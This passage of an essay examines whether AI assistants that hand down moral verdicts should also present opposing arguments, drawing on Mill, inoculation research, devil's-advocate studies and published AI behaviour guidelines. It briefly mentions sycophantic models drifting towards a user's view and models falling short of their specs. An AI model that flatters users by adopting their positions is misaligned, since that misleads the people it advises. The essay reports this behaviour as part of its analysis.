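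Writing the profile in advance is sensible, because an agent that made up its position as it went along might drift towards the user's view, as sycophantic models do, or contradict whatever she said.

There is little evidence that CONSIDER works. Sixteen experts tried it in February 2026 and discussed its risks, but Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have not yet tested whether it helps users understand their own views or makes them more ready to talk to people who disagree. The prototype runs on Llama 3, an old model from Meta, and cannot search the web. It is instructed to be curious about evidence a user brings up without necessarily disputing it, so it could leave a false rumour about refugees unchallenged.

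CONSIDER also deals with a slightly different problem from Mill's, which is how to get people to talk when millions already disagree, as they do about immigration. If nearly everyone had taken the same view from an assistant, there might be few real opponents for a model to imitate. A model could still argue well in defense of torture, because people have defended it for centuries. It might do worse at defending the choice of embryos for height if everyone came to oppose the practice before anyone had written a serious case for it.

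### Asking instead of telling

An advisor can make people think without arguing for the other side. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai distinguish authority machines, which tell users what is right, from inspiration machines, which help them work it out. In one of their examples, Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or point at the window so that she sees it for herself. If she later learns that Rahij is unreliable, that gives her reason to doubt that it was raining only if she took his word for it.

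In the torture example, an attack on the assistants' reputation would therefore do less to weaken the belief of people who had worked out, with an assistant's help, why torture is wrong.

An authority machine might tell someone to order the vegan pizza instead of the steak, while an inspiration machine might ask why she would choose one over the other. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai want advisors to make people more willing to do the right thing, even when it requires some personal sacrifice, and they doubt that following orders achieves this. They also object to advisors that apply values the user has entered beforehand, because such advisors never question those values and the user may feel that she has no more moral thinking to do.

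They favour a Socratic advisor, an idea they take from Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers. It would ask users what they mean by a word, whether a reason is their best one, and whether two of their claims contradict each other. It could also supply facts and point out biases.

Phrasing advice as a question is not enough to make users think. "Are you sure you want to order steak?" is close to an instruction, while a flat statement can start someone thinking if she treats it as a claim to test. An advisor can control its wording more easily than how users take the advice, and the laptop experiment suggests that users may treat anything that sounds like a verdict as an answer. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai admit that questioning is tiring and can be infuriating, and that people expect assistants to make life easier.

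Questions can expose a gap in someone's grounds for a view but may not fill it. A user who has to explain why torture is wrong when hundreds of lives are at stake may discover that she can't. Mill thought admitting ignorance was a good first step towards a stable belief. But if the conversation stops there, she may be easier to persuade than before. She also needs to hear the campaigners' best arguments, and some replies to them, before the campaign starts.

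### What the companies ask of their models

Few people will look for a tool that disagrees with them, so the behaviour of ordinary assistants matters more. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues suggest that these assistants could switch to structured disagreement when a user raises a contested moral topic. OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for something milder in their published documents on how their models should behave.

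The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec makes human agency one of five central values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention consequences they have overlooked and help them reflect, but the choice stays with the user, even if the model predicts that they will change their mind after more thought.

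That passage protects users from having the model's judgment replace their own, but it does not clearly require the model to give them reasons to doubt what they already think. An assistant could tell a user that torture is wrong, leave her free to disagree, and never mention the second bomb.

In *sharing the latest model spec*, which introduced an earlier version of the spec, OpenAI asked models to avoid steering users in pursuit of an agenda and to be willing to explore any topic from any perspective. But users have to ask for the opposing perspective, and those who have never heard it may not know it exists.

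Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes closer to what Mill wanted. It asks Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and to be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks to so many people that small nudges could affect a whole society. The constitution also asks Claude to be willing to make the strongest case for positions it does not hold, in terms that people who hold them would recognise and endorse. Mill asked much the same of teachers, although he doubted that anyone could do it without believing the case.

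The constitution asks Claude to hold back its own opinion mainly on questions where reasonable, informed people disagree. If half the country supports euthanasia, an assistant has good reason to present both sides. If support grows to 95%, the question may no longer look contested, and the assistant has less reason to mention the case against. It could then stop presenting that case when few people are left to argue it.

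Models also don't always follow these documents. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about how models should behave, and found consistency gaps of up to 20%. It covered behaviour in general, such as whether a model makes unrealistic guarantees, so it provides little evidence about how models handle opposing views.

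In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic measured more directly how often models acknowledge opposing views when they answer political requests. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28%. Both models are now old, and the test covered politics, so the figures may not apply to moral advice today. An answer can also acknowledge an opposing view in only one sentence, which is far less than Mill wanted.

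Vague rules make compliance harder to judge. Under one OpenAI rule, models should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. In August 2025 the company gave this rule as an example, saying people could interpret it in many ways.

### Whether an opponent has to mean it

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested something close to Mill's preference for sincere opponents in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). People who faced a sincere dissenter thought of more and better ideas than people who faced someone the researchers had asked to play devil's advocate. This was true for all three kinds of devil's advocate they tested, including one who held the view she was asked to argue for. In a related study from the same year, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of further support for what they already believed.

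One explanation is that a sincere dissenter takes a risk. Someone who disagrees with the whole group and expects to be disliked for it probably has a reason, so the others wonder what it is. When researchers have assigned the role, the others already know why the person is disagreeing. An AI risks even less than a human devil's advocate, so its users might think no harder than Nemeth's participants did when the dissent was assigned.

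That result may be less bad than it sounds when the belief is correct. Inoculation works partly by prompting people to think of their own support for a view after they meet an objection. A devil's advocate who has that effect could make a true belief last longer, even if nobody becomes more open-minded. The same effect would be harmful in a society whose shared belief was wrong. In 1958, an AI playing devil's advocate might have left its users with better excuses for opposing interracial marriage. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues list a similar danger for CONSIDER, that people who feel attacked will become more convinced of what they already believed.

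Landes, Voinea and Uszkai argue that a speaker need not be sincere to teach someone something. In their example, Sonja is a biologist writing a paper, and a colleague always jokes that she has messed up her statistics. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft and she finds a mistake, so she learns from him although she knows he is joking. In another version, she laughs and forgets the joke, but checks her work when a colleague with training in statistics seriously asks whether she has made a mistake. People can learn from an advisor without thinking that it believes what it says, but they do need to think that what it says is worth considering.

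AI opponents can apparently pass that test. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, studied 527 Americans who argued about subjects such as postal voting and oil drilling. Some defended their own view against a chatbot, while others argued against their own view and the chatbot defended it. A comparison group of 58 people wrote essays alone, for or against what they believed. Two weeks later, the researchers invited participants back to do the same task on a new subject.

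People who defended their own view by arguing with the chatbot moved 0.43 standard deviations further towards the other side than people who defended it in an essay. They also scored 0.74 standard deviations higher on understanding the other side's perspective. They took the chatbot's arguments seriously even though they knew it was a machine.

People who played devil's advocate against the chatbot scored 0.53 standard deviations lower on understanding the other side than people who wrote an essay against their own view. Perhaps the chatbot kept reminding them of the reasons for their original view. They did better when the chatbot discussed the subject cooperatively than when it debated them. Their general tendency to take other people's perspectives rose slightly between the two sessions, but the researchers had not planned that analysis, and the essay group used for comparison had only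 ten people.

Zhu's team found no overall advantage for using AI. People who defended their view against an AI became less supportive of democratic norms than those who wrote essays in favour of their view. The study was about hostility between political camps, so it did not test whether people could explain their views better afterwards or defend them against a later attack.

Neither study shows whether an AI opponent would work better if people thought it was sincere. To test this, researchers could show all participants the same argument for torture, telling half that it was the model's usual answer and the other half that the researchers had asked the model to make the case. They would then count the new reasons each group thought of, for or against torture.

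Once an assistant has led nearly everyone to adopt its default view, its usual answers will agree with theirs. It can then oppose them only by arguing for a view other than its own, so any disadvantage of insincere opposition would appear where Mill thought opposition was most needed.

### One answer in three forms

An assistant could also build some opposition into an ordinary answer. Suppose someone asks whether it is ever right to torture a prisoner to find a bomb. The shortest answer gives only a verdict:

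> No. Torturing a prisoner is wrong, even to find a bomb.

A second answer adds reasons:

> No. Torture uses a person's own pain to break his will while he is tied up and cannot defend himself. It also damages the people who carry it out, and a government that allows it once will find it easier to allow it again.

A third gives the strongest objections and answers them:

> No, although there is a serious case for it. Hundreds of people might die, and a few hours of pain can seem small compared with that. But this assumes that the police have the right man, that he knows where the bomb is, and that they can tell when he is lying, and they can rarely be sure of all three. You might also think that he gave up his rights when he helped to plant the bomb. But we take away a murderer's freedom without letting the guards beat him, so guilty people lose only some of their rights. The hardest case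 is one in which the police are certain. I think torture would still be wrong then, because it treats a helpless person as a thing to be used, though some thoughtful people disagree.

The first two answers might win over equally many people at first, since giving reasons made moral advice only slightly more persuasive in earlier experiments. Inoculation research predicts the differences would appear later. Someone who read only the verdict would have no defence when the campaign began. Reasons alone would probably make people more confident but give them little protection if they had hardly ever heard anyone defend torture. Reasons should help more in a country where people already knew the question was contested.

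The third answer should protect people best against the arguments it deals with, such as the claim that the prisoner has forfeited his rights. It might protect them less against the invented story about the foreign intelligence service, which it doesn't mention. Readers might remember to ask how that service knew it had the right man, but they would have to make the connection themselves. McGuire's students best resisted new arguments when they had read both supporting reasons and answers to objections, so the best answer would probably combine the second and third.

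An even better version might stop after the first objection and ask the user to reply, since people resisted attacks on equality best when they had both written their own answers and read a prepared one. All these predictions apply results from experiments on beliefs people already held to moral views they have just taken from an AI. They also assume that people read the whole answer.

A company that judged the three answers by asking users the same day whether they agreed could easily choose the wrong one. Facing objections made some of McGuire's students a little less sure of their beliefs until those beliefs were attacked, so the answer that best protected users' beliefs against later attacks might at first seem the least convincing.

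### The costs of a good opponent

Many users don't want opposition, and some of them are right. A man who asks whether he can stop visiting his violent father does not need to hear the strongest case for continuing. Opposition suits general questions better, such as a student's question about torture for an essay. But even on these questions, companies compete for users, who may prefer an assistant that agrees with them. Mowshowitz notes that users can explicitly override the principles OpenAI places at user level, so they could probably tell an assistant to stop raising objections. An assistant could offer objections and let users decline, but those who accepted would probably be people who already like to hear both sides.

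If an assistant presents both sides, the same company shapes the attack and the defence. The company can make its own view look strong, even unintentionally, by choosing weak objections, and users who have never met a real opponent would not notice. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues warn that a biased model might draw its opponents from a narrow range of moral outlooks while appearing to offer variety. A user might hear three objections to a ban on torture, all about saving lives, and never hear the view that a terrorist deserves to suffer. Using assistants from two companies would help only if their models left out different outlooks.

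Anthropic's standard suggests a way to check for this. Researchers could ask people who hold the opposing view to read the AI's version of their case, mixed with versions by other supporters, and try to pick it out. Assistants could also send users to arguments by people who believed them. For example, Jeremy Bentham, who helped educate Mill, defended the use of torture in some emergencies, in manuscripts he never published. Reading him would come closer to Mill's ideal than reading a speech the assistant made up, though the assistant would still be choosing whom the user read.

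A good opponent will also persuade some people. If the accepted view is correct, the people it persuades will be worse off, and a bad argument may reach people who would otherwise never have heard it. Participants in Zhu's study moved towards the side the chatbot defended, and AI systems have beaten elite debaters at changing people's minds. A weak opponent would be safer, but users would learn less from it.

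Whether arguing with an AI opponent is worthwhile depends partly on how likely people are to face a real campaign against a correct view they hold. Suppose that arguing with the AI persuades 5% of people to give up the view. Among the rest, it halves the share that a later campaign would win over, from 30% to 15%. If the campaign comes, about 81% of people still hold the view, compared with 70% if nobody had argued with the AI. If it never comes, the figures are 95% and 100%. On these numbers, arguing with the AI leaves more people with the correct view on average only if the chance of a campaign is above about 32%.

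Mill would not have judged it by that number alone, because he thought a true opinion was worth understanding even if nobody ever attacked it. The calculation also assumes that the accepted view is correct. If that view is wrong, as the majority's view of interracial marriage was in 1958, persuading the 5% is a benefit.
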